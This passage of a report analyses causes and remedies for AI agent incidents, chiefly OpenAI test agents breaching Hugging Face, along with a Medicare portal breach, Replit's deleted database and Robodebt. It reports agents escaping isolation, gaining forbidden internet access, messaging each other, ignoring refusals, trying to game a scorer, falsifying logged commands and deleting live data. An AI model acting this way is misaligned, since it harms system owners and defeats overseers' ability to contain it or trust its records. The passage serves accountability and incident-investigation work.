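The Shapley value also does not show which factor an organisation should fix. Suppose an agent has two routes to the internet and either would be enough. Whichever route is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders again gives each one half. Removing one factor was enough in the first example, but here both routes must be closed, even though the Shapley values are identical. The but-for test also fails here, because it finds that neither route made a difference.

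The result also depends on how the analyst counts the factors, even when the break-in is the same. Suppose that any one of the 14 exposed logins that one agent found would have been enough. If the analyst counts them as a single factor, "credentials", the skill gets half the credit. If the analyst lists all 14 separately, the skill gets full credit unless it comes first in the ordering, so its share rises to 14/15, or 93%, and each login gets 1/210.

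To choose a repair, an organisation needs to know what effort and side effects each one involves, how well it works and what other routes it leaves open. Cancelling 14 logins may take an hour, but people will expose other logins. Making the model less skilled would prevent more kinds of break-in, but might also make it useless for the work its developer wanted. Often the best choice is to combine several easy repairs.

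### What each party named as the cause

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings. In its security analysis, OpenAI cited weak isolation as a further factor. Its plan covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response.

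Governments put more weight on management. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

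| Case | Who | Cause named | Remedy | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, weak isolation | Stricter isolation, monitoring, new training, faster response | Interfaces, technical permission, propensity |
| Hugging Face | California | Poor oversight and a culture that favoured growth | A court order for safer testing, and penalties | Institutional permission |
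| Medicare | Australian government | An agent that ignored refusals, an outdated portal | Portal offline, data to move to a newer site, a review of procedures | Interfaces, technical permission |
| Database | Replit | An agent that could alter live data | Separate test and live databases | Technical permission |
| Robodebt | Royal Commission | An unlawful method that officials failed to stop | Clearer law on automated decisions and a body to audit them | Institutional permission, delegated authority |

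Replit's remedy fits its stated cause most closely. The Australian government's plan to move the Medicare data deals with the old portal, but OpenAI's agents could still encounter another weak website. The government cannot retrain those agents, so correcting their persistence is up to OpenAI.

OpenAI's plan for its research systems covers most of the causes it listed, although none of the plan's four headings is about broken test questions. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because an alert reached staff on 27 June, and they linked it to ExploitGym and the message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

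An incident on 20 September was an early test of the new measures. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's allegation that another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, whereas in July it did so 11 days after the agents first accessed the internet. But the run continued for two more hours because nothing stopped it automatically. If this account is right, detection had improved considerably, but isolation had failed again and the response was still too slow.

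California's remedies are less specific. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that the state wants a court to order safe testing and development. Such an order could address poor oversight if it spells out what OpenAI must do. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, which would hardly change a large company's culture. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be much higher.

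OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI could still be at fault even if other companies have the same problem.

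Some official statements identify the wrong source. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the model that caused most of the damage was for internal research only. Tighter rules on public releases would not have covered it, though rules on internal testing might have.

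SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026), which summarises a review by the security project OWASP, attributes the incidents to insufficient restrictions on agents. The review recommends isolating agents and giving them narrow credentials because instructions alone cannot reliably contain them. The deleted database supports that view. OpenAI's experiments suggest that instructions can still make dangerous attempts much rarer, so instructions and restrictions complement each other.

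### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR reconstructed what the agents did and why, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded three topics from the investigation: the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's planned remedies. METR could identify contributing factors but not judge whether OpenAI had fixed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover the training and the remedies, and could take weeks or months.

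METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that it mentioned every important omission, but also that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when drafting the report. A reader commenting on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

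The investigators also disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's team believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises, and OpenAI's report gives a similar account. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check. If METR is right, the attack was partly caused by a false belief about the test, and removing solutions from Hugging Face might not have prevented it.

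### Hindsight and missing records

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. Agents had left messages for each other in May, and an OpenAI team had seen them do this and gain forbidden internet access. These events support California's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen a breach, but they do not show how obvious the danger was at the time. If staff had investigated 500 similar alerts that year and found 499 harmless, letting the test continue on 27 June would look more reasonable than if there had been only three alerts. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts there were or how many were harmless.

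The best way to carry out the third step would be to rerun the test with one source changed. METR could not do this with the main research model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the same model would have attacked if none of its tasks had been impossible.

METR also estimates that its records cover only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but successful tampering might have left no trace. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made errors that METR did not notice for some time. The broad account is probably sound, since messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's own investigation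 support it, but this evidence cannot establish exactly how much any one factor contributed.

The number of incidents is uncertain. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The count also depends on how loss of control is defined. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill that would include any system acting contrary to its instructions, which would cover Replit's agent. Other definitions they cite require that people have no clear way to regain control, which would exclude all four cases here.

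Most of what the public knows about the agent's actions in the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI's own review, because the government had not noticed them. The account of the deleted database comes largely from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe what caused the deletion.

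Robodebt is the best documented of the four incidents, although its software was the simplest. The Royal Commission could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, which is how the public learned who had seen the early legal warnings. California has had less success obtaining records so far. It says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, although a court could order the company to produce more.
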